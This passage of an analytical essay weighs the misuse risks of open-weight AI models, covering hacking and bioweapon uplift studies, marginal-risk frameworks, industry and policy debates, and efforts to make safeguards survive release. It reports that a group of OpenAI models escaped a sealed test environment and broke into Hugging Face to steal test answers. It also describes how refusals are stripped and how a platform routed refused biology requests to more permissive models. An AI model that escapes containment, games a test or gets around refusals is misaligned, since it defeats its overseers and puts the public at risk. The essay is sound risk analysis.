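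Tom's Hardware found the study less surprising than Anthropic did. It noted that models stripped of their safeguards are already common and that running this one at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. But the criminal groups and governments that can rent or buy that much are also the most likely to know how to use a good exploit.

None of these tests documents a crime. Glazzard and colleagues judged in May 2026 that AI had not significantly disrupted cybercrime, but none of these three Chinese models had come out by then, so that finding doesn't cover their effects. It does show that criminals had access to useful AI for some time without causing an upheaval, which is a reason not to assume that every new skill in a test will quickly appear in attacks.

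An attacker's gains also depend on how quickly defenders use the same skills. Through its restricted program for Mythos Preview, Anthropic helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Open-weight models can also help defenders, sometimes because they refuse fewer requests. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after American models declined to help.

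## Biological and chemical weapons

Uplift is harder to establish for these weapons than for hacking. For now, a person still has to grow the virus or release the gas, and good advice only helps someone who can act on it. These weapons could also do much more harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that an attack that set off an epidemic might kill about 2.5 million people, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million.

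### What an attacker needs

Very few people want to kill many people with biological or chemical weapons. Righetti roughly estimates that among biologists with doctorates who could make a dangerous virus, about 3 in 10 million would try in a given year.

Those who do try need equipment and materials, the skill to do delicate laboratory work, enough of a working chemical or biological agent, and a way to get it to their victims. They also have to go unnoticed by suppliers, neighbors and the police, possibly for months. The hardest part depends on the weapon. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, so the damage is limited by how much the attacker can produce and deliver. Laboratory work matters more for a contagious disease, because it can spread without the attacker's help.

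The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several specialists worry about groups like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Righetti estimates that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Some lone gunmen have killed more people than the cult did that day, so money and determination are not enough. The specialists fear that AI could supply some of what such a group lacks.

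Righetti identifies three tasks that future AI systems might make easier: finding a suitable pathogen, learning the laboratory skills, and planning an operation that escapes detection. A text model can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed or point out weaknesses in a plan, but it can't supply materials, provide manual skill or prevent witnesses from calling the police.

As with fraud, much of what an attacker would ask looks innocent. The laboratory work is largely the same as in a vaccine project, so a guarded model will teach it to almost anyone. An unguarded copy mainly helps with requests whose purpose is obvious, such as choosing an agent for its ability to kill, and it loses that advantage if the developer filtered the relevant biology out of its training data.

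### How help at each step adds up

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The numbers below are invented. Each percentage is the chance of completing a step, given success at the others.

| | Materials | Laboratory work | Production | Delivery | Secrecy | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% | 5% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.09% |
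| Model doubles the chance in the laboratory | 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.18% |
| Model makes laboratory success certain | 50% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Model doubles the chance at every step | 100% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 2.9% |

Even with a perfect laboratory tutor, this attacker has a 98% chance of failure, because the other steps are as hard as before. Doubling the chance of success at each of the five steps helps more, making the whole attack 32 times as likely to succeed, even though the laboratory work still fails nine times out of ten.

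A small chance of success also matters more when many people try. If 20 attackers each had a 0.09% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2%. At 2.9% each, it would be about 44%.

In practice, the steps affect each other more than this calculation allows. For example, a model that speeds up the laboratory work also gives the police less time to detect the work. But the experts Righetti interviewed described the defenses similarly, comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese. No single defense stops every attack, and removing several weakens protection more than removing one.

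Righetti applied this reasoning to attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. In the model, about 89,000 people can currently engineer an epidemic virus, and the chance that any of them causes an epidemic in a given year is 0.15%. Righetti imagined an AI system that enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps write satisfactory attack plans. The number of capable people rises to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%. The chance rises by a smaller factor than the number of people, partly because Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

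That last figure is a very rough estimate, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar but slightly lower figures, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. All of these figures assume that nobody adds further protections. That is reasonable for the safeguards on an unguarded copy of a model, but checks by companies that make DNA to order could still reduce the risk.

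### The 2023 experiment and the first controlled trials

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model without safeguards would help an attacker. Biosecurity researchers at MIT and the non-profit SecureBio recruited 17 people, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be bioterrorists seeking the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which the researchers thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, the ordinary one and one with its safeguards removed.

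The stripped model nearly always tried to help with such requests, which the ordinary model nearly always refused. All but one participant found the stripped model much more useful. Nobody obtained all the information they needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. The models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents. Critics objected that the study had no comparison group using only a search engine. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the evidence about open models and bioterrorism, argued that much of the case for restricting open models rested on one questionable experiment without a control group.

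The criticism is correct and quite damaging. The study shows that removing a model's safeguards makes it more willing to help, but it can't show that the help was better than what people could find online. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that a model makes information quicker and easier to use, even if the information is available elsewhere. That may well be true, but they would have needed a search-only group to measure it. They also accepted that the dangers of the models of the time arguably did not yet outweigh the benefits of openness.

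*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more realistic studies with clear controls, though some had already begun to appear. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams used either the web alone or the web and a model, and the model made no significant difference. Anthropic also found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, which tested both the ordinary Claude 3 and a helpful-only version. That trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but most later trials covered only biology, so there is much less evidence on whether models help people make chemical weapons.

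The next generation of models helped people more on written tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people with the weaker Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

### On the screen and in the laboratory

Two larger studies came out in February 2026 and reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) had novices work in a real laboratory.

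| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Task | Eight sets of biology problems | Five laboratory tasks resembling the process of building a virus |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4, later GPT-5 |
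| Safeguards | On | Safety filters off |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

In the computer study, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The newest models in May 2026 scored 55% to 61% by themselves. The novices apparently ignored or misused a lot of good advice.

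In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they wanted from models with their safeguards on. For those models and questions, removing the safeguards would have helped little. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards for biology, so removing them now makes more of a difference.

The laboratory trial is more informative about uplift because it tested what people could do. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit Active Site, told participants what to achieve but gave them no instructions for doing it. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

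Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The companies' safety filters were off, so filters can't explain the poor result. The models still had their refusal training, so the study didn't fully test a model with its safeguards removed. But the tasks were ordinary laboratory work, which models are unlikely to refuse.

The AI group did better in some ways. More of them grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results statistically and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a considerable benefit.

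The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI really doubled the odds of success. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, had earlier set the threshold for danger at 10 extra people in every 100. The upper end of the main result's margin of error is 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%, so the trial doesn't quite rule out a gain of that size.

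Participants in the trial didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or combine the tasks into a single project, as an attacker would. Hong and colleagues had also made some tasks easier than they would be in practice. The trial therefore didn't measure how much an attacker would gain from help at every step.

The computer and laboratory studies used many of the same models, so their different results are good evidence that exam scores overstate how much a model helps a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

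### Is practical skill still the bottleneck?

One explanation for the laboratory result is that novices lacked practical skill, which a text model is bad at teaching. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so they may have needed to watch someone do the work. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

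If this explanation is right, uplift for novices will grow slowly even as models improve. The Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy said in September 2026 that chatbots' net effect on today's risk was relatively limited, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. He was more concerned about models designed for biological research.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". They frequently suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices couldn't tell. SecureBio and the think tank RAND analyzed participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The analysis suggests that a lack of practical skill wasn't the only barrier.

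This matters because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than poor manual skills. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. AISI's finding that models now surpass PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting also suggests that their advice has improved.

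AI agents may also make specialized biology software easier to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, predicts that people will soon ask biology questions of agents that run several specialized tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of these tools are open source and have no safeguards. A copy of an AI model with its safeguards removed, if it could operate these tools, would let its owner do some things that currently require training.

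Both explanations are probably partly right. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 couldn't turn a novice into a virologist, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Good scores on written tests are also weak evidence about the newer models, because the 2025 models scored well too. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants is the obvious way to settle the matter.

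The AI company Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise the company ran before releasing its Beam model, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The exercise involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce statistically significant results. It also compared Beam with Kimi K3 instead of with the internet alone. This is a sensible way to test whether Beam adds to what people can already download, but it would show no difference if both models were equally helpful to a terrorist.

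Anthropic has become less confident that its models are safe without strong safeguards. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it judges that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models. The trials with novices don't cover such users, who already have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked.

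### What Anthropic found in its own records

The same publication, from September 2026, contains the best public evidence of how skilled users try to use AI for dangerous biology. In it, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence before.

The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it.

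In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning similar work on another virus. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which Anthropic estimated provided mainly clerical help.

The filters blocked less in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on a family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In the last two cases, which involved toxins, the researchers described mostly medical aims, and the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge the intentions of experts doing original research.

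Anthropic did not claim that the scientists described in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* meant any harm, and it did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. The headline makes the cases sound more definite than they were. Anthropic also found about 35 research projects in 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret weapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

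None of the five cases depended on an unguarded copy. Anthropic could discover them because Claude is a closed model, so the requests passed through systems the company could monitor. It banned the accounts and shared its findings on the first case with governments and other AI companies.

Monitoring stopped the work only briefly. The operator of the covert platform regained access within days, its customers kept reaching Claude through services that don't retain the content of conversations, and the virus research continued.

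The platform's developer had also built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After the bans, the developer changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models, and tested that the forbidden questions never reached Claude. This is some of the clearest evidence for the actor premise, because it shows someone systematically looking for models that wouldn't refuse. Anthropic did not name the other models, and they may have had safeguards.

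Unlike the lone amateurs in most of the trials, these users have training, laboratories and colleagues, so a model mainly saves them time. Some also have the support of a government, which could pay for the hardware to run even the largest open-weight models privately.

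## Whether releasing the weights adds to the danger

After Anthropic's bans, the platform's developer sent the biology questions to other companies' models. This illustrates the main objection to the evil twin argument, which is that attackers already have other models, search engines and people who can help them. If an unguarded copy of a new model offers nothing beyond these, releasing the weights may do little harm, even if the copy looks alarming in a test. On this view, developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could do anyway.

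### The case for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this objection into a method. The 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which both have an interest in open models. They argued that anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse should do six things:

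1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defenses.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. One of the six was the 2023 bioterrorism experiment with a stripped Llama 2, which lacked the search-only group it needed for the fourth step. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but isn't enough by itself to show that open models increase the danger.

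They then assessed two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because hackers had used such software for years and defenders could run it on their own systems first. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judges the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed long before open image models, and an earlier Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the tuned model, people with no skill can use it. Some of these models run on a phone. The developer of a closed image model can at least try to block such requests.

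The two results show why a single verdict on "open models" is of little use, and how quickly a verdict can go out of date. The hacking analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance toward attackers. In 2026 GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, found unknown flaws in a web browser with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anyone repeating the analysis today would have to defend both assumptions again, and might well reach a different result.

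Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer their method as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't include a comparison of the added risk with the benefits of openness, or the downsides of withholding a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The Wilson Center, a think tank, has recently made a more political version of this objection. *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the real obstacles to building weapons of mass destruction are expertise, laboratories, materials and the risk of detection, rather than access to written information. It adds that closed models can provide much of the same information, and that foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does to its own developers.

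The point about obstacles fits the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better at the core tasks. The comparison with closed models has weakened because companies have strengthened their biology filters, and Anthropic's filters forced one of the researchers it caught to use its weakest models. The point about foreign models is a good reason to doubt that one country's restrictions would achieve much, but it doesn't justify releasing a model more capable than any other open-weight model in the world.

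### How companies use the idea

AI companies have since begun to consider marginal risk when making decisions, as OpenAI did when it decided to release gpt-oss. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety frameworks that thirteen developers had published by October 2025. At least six mentioned or implied a comparison with other developers' models, but they made it in different ways.

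| Company | What its framework compared a model with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security |
| Meta | What would happen without this particular model |
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
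| Anthropic | A rival's model that has passed, or soon will pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |

The result can depend on what a model is compared with. If Amazon compares its models with internet search, its standard hardly changes from year to year. Microsoft's standard becomes easier to meet whenever anyone releases a better open-weight model. Meta's is even easier to meet when two models are equally dangerous, because an attacker could use either one in place of the other.

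OpenAI said it would relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released such a model, and only if relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in London doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company often struggles to measure its own model's dangerous skills, and it knows much less about a rival's model or safeguards. Open weights make a rival model easier to assess, since anyone can download and test it. Yet Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. Casper and colleagues wrote in August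 2026 that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Even an accurate comparison can mislead. Williams and colleagues point out that a second dangerous model adds misuse risk unless attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. These conditions are often not met. A terrorist may never have heard of an obscure model with weak safeguards, while a famous company's release could put the same ability in front of millions of people. An attacker could also gain from using both models if one is good at planning and the other at writing code.

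### Small steps add up

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with a search engine alone, and each new open-weight model raises that chance by three percentage points. Every developer compares its model only with the previous one and decides that three points is too small to matter. After ten releases, the attacker's chance is 40%.

Real tests could easily miss steps of this size. Even the 2026 laboratory trial would probably have missed a doubling of novices' odds of success. A developer that finds "no significant difference" between its model and the last one may still have added three points.

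*International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends measuring against a fixed level of risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one possible fixed comparison, a "pre-AI" baseline, which is the world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example above, the tenth model adds 30 points against the pre-AI baseline and three against the post-AI one. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies still share no common baseline.

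The two numbers measure different things, so choosing between them is a mistake. The objection is partly right, because the attacker still has a 37% chance if the tenth developer withholds its model, so the 30 points don't measure what that developer could prevent. But "only three points" is a poor reason to call the release safe, because all nine earlier developers could have said the same. The total needs a limit, and no single company is well placed to set one.

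Adding up small steps works only if each developer counts its own step. When several developers are about to release similar models, each can claim that its release adds nothing because the others will go ahead anyway. They could all be right and still, together, have created the whole danger. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine's exposure would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some countries would hold all five mines liable.

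A moving baseline is especially risky for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but argues that developers must not justify an open release just by comparing it with their previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Comparing an open release with a closed model has a similar flaw. If the closed model turns out to be helping terrorists, its developer can add a filter the next day. An open model released because it was "no worse" would then be much more dangerous than the closed one, and would stay that way because its weights can't be recalled.

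### Do defenders gain as much?

A release also gives the model to people who protect others. If it helps them more than it helps attackers, it could lower the total risk.

Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI argued in 2025 that security often favors attackers, because a defender has to block every weakness and an attacker has to find only one. They also worried that institutions might react too slowly, even where defenders have the advantage in theory.

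The asymmetry favors attackers at the point of entry, but they often face further defenses once inside. Suppose a company's network has 100 ways in, each with a 1% chance of having a usable flaw. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 63%, so an attacker will probably get in. If the attacker must then get past three more barriers, each of which independently stops 70% of attempts, only about 2.7% of intruders will get through all three. Kapoor and colleagues relied on layered defenses like these when they judged the marginal risk for hacking to be low, and added that defenders can see inside their own systems.

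How much defenders gain from having the same model therefore depends on the kind of harm. A company that runs a model on its own code can fix the flaws it finds before an attacker looks for them. Someone whose classmate makes a fake sexual image of them gains nothing from having the same image model. In biology, an attack might take months to prepare, while a vaccine might take years to develop.

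In July 2026 this disagreement became a public fight. Moonshot AI had announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that the British and American institutes assessed that month, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight*, 25 companies and organizations signed at first, and 52 more, including Google and OpenAI, soon joined. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

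The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous because they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. It adds that many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and improve it.

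That last argument comes from open-source software and applies only partly to open-weight models. When volunteers find a flaw in a web server, its owners install the fix because they want to be safe. When researchers improve an open-weight model's safeguards, honest users may switch to the new version, but a criminal can keep the old one or remove the safeguards from the new one. Outside scrutiny can still reveal that a model is dangerous, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

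### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence for the letter's point about defenders comes from Hugging Face, which signed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke in that same month through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agent had done.

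Staff first tried leading closed models. The analysis required submitting the attacker's actual commands and code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving the company's systems.

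This is a real case of safeguards hurting a defender, which makes it more persuasive than a hypothetical one. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer its questions and that it could run itself to keep all the data in-house, but only the second requires open weights. A closed model that a developer had unlocked for approved defenders, like the version of Gemini 4 that Google now offers, might also have answered the questions. However, Hugging Face needed the model immediately, and an emergency is a bad time to apply for special access. The company advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

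At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the attacker was a group of OpenAI models. During an internal test, they had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

In the best-known example of open weights helping a defender, the attack came from closed models and no criminal was involved. The example supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't inherently safe. It is little evidence of whether open weights help defenders more than criminals, since it doesn't show how much criminals gain from open weights.

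In response to such cases, 37 companies, including Hugging Face, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Siemens, founded an alliance to promote open models for cyber defense. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the alliance accepts that open models lack guardrails against helping with cyberattacks, and wants to combine openness with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse. These goals seem reasonable, but the evil twin argument is about people who will remove the safeguards and ignore the rules.

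### Anthropic's answer

Among the large American developers, Anthropic was conspicuously absent from the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of trying to protect its closed-model business. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

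Amodei agreed that open weights potentially carry a higher risk of misuse, because developers can't easily monitor them and can't withdraw them. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about this, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This seems clearly right. According to LeMagIT, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI strategist Dean Ball suggested that the government didn't need a ban, because agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies back away from Chinese models. This subtler proposal has the same flaw, because legal uncertainty wouldn't deter a fraudster who has downloaded a copy.

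Amodei proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from training on American models' answers at industrial scale to copy their abilities. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would have to be global to work against misuse, so China would need to take part. Amodei thinks this is possible because biological attacks threaten China too.

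The main disagreement with the letter is over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it necessarily does, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions. But a test before release, which can measure what a model knows and can do, can't easily measure whether hospitals, software companies and the police will use the model better than criminals do.

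The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. Professionals also need open models for work on sensitive data and for authorized security testing. The firm wants regulation to focus on what a model can do and on enforceable controls.

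Companies on both sides of this debate have a financial interest in it. Anthropic earns its money from closed models. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that people need to run open ones and has announced that it will buy Hugging Face. These interests are a reason to check the companies' evidence, but we can't use them to determine who is right about defenders.

### The lag as preparation time

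Closed models have so far reached each new level of hacking skill before open ones. AISI argues that this gives defenders some time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave models up to five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically skilled novice to ones suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. It then compared the results with those of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the simulated company network that AISI also used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven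 months older.

AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months its internal tests had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate covers only hacking and comes from just two open-weight models. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI probably underestimated the open models a little.

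The open models were also much cheaper. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was weaker at this task, but an attacker may accept that because 70 attempts with it cost about as much as one with Claude.

AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out the following month and produced nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview on one benchmark. The American institute CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best closed models. The jump doesn't seem to have given defenders any extra time.

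Defenders can do useful work in four months. The selected defenders who received Mythos Preview early found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, because someone has to write a fix and then every hospital, factory and town council that uses the software has to install it. Many take longer than four months, and some never install it. Four months is also far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, although a company that sells DNA might be able to improve its checks on customers in that time.

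The lag is also the only time defenders have to prepare. Removing the safeguards after an open release takes almost no extra time, given that one developer reported doing so with a new Google model within 90 minutes.

Marginal risk is easier to judge in terms of time. Suppose a developer could release a model's weights today, and a rival will release an equally capable open model in three months. Releasing the weights today brings the danger forward by three months. If defenders had only four months to prepare, they lose most of that time. So even if someone else will release such a model anyway, that may be a poor excuse for releasing one now.

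In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can filter requests and check who their customers are, and that releasing the weights of models like Kimi K3 completely changes this. Rules for those companies would then cover a shrinking share of the models attackers can use. Clark also expects such models to bring great benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

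### What the law and hosting sites require

As of December 2026, the rules put most of the responsibility on the original developer and very little on the person who removes the safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements, mainly those on documentation. The exemption doesn't apply to models that the law classes as posing "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

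Marginal risk also matters under these rules. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, appears to let them consider existing open models when deciding how carefully to guard their own weights against theft. This makes sense for a single company, since there is little point in closely guarding a model when anyone can download a similar one. But each open release could lower the security that other companies have to maintain. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

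No US federal law requires developers to test a model before releasing its weights. Chatham House noted in July that the government's recently introduced approval windows for new models were voluntary. According to Clark, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body that would examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later by law. The developer of an open-weight model would have to act on a bad result before release, because it could not recall the weights afterward.

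People who modify models mostly escape these rules. Under 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, someone who alters a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, and abliteration needs no training at all. The threshold is a sensible way to spare the many small companies that adapt models for ordinary work, but it also exempts nearly everyone who strips safeguards, however dangerous the result. They can still break other laws, for example by helping with a particular crime.

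Hosting sites decide for themselves which models to remove. Hugging Face has been inconsistent. It took down the GLM-5.3 copy that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but left up the same maker's other "unrestricted" models. If the advertising was the reason for the removal, makers of similar models can avoid removal by writing blander descriptions.

Removing models from hosting sites would do the most good where the danger comes from a specialized model. Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of general image models, but both feasible and justified to crack down on versions made specifically to produce sexual images of people without their consent. People without technical skill need these ready-made versions, and a site can recognize them by their purpose. A language model with its safeguards removed is harder to deal with, because a novelist, a security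 tester and a fraudster may all use the same file.

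## Safeguards meant to survive release

Lawmakers and hosting sites can act against a stripped model only after someone has made it. Releasing a model's weights would be less risky if the model were hard to turn into an evil twin. Ordinary refusal training doesn't make this hard, because a little further training undoes it. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, to build models that break when their refusals are removed, and to keep dangerous knowledge out of models in the first place.

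### Blocking the training or spoiling the result

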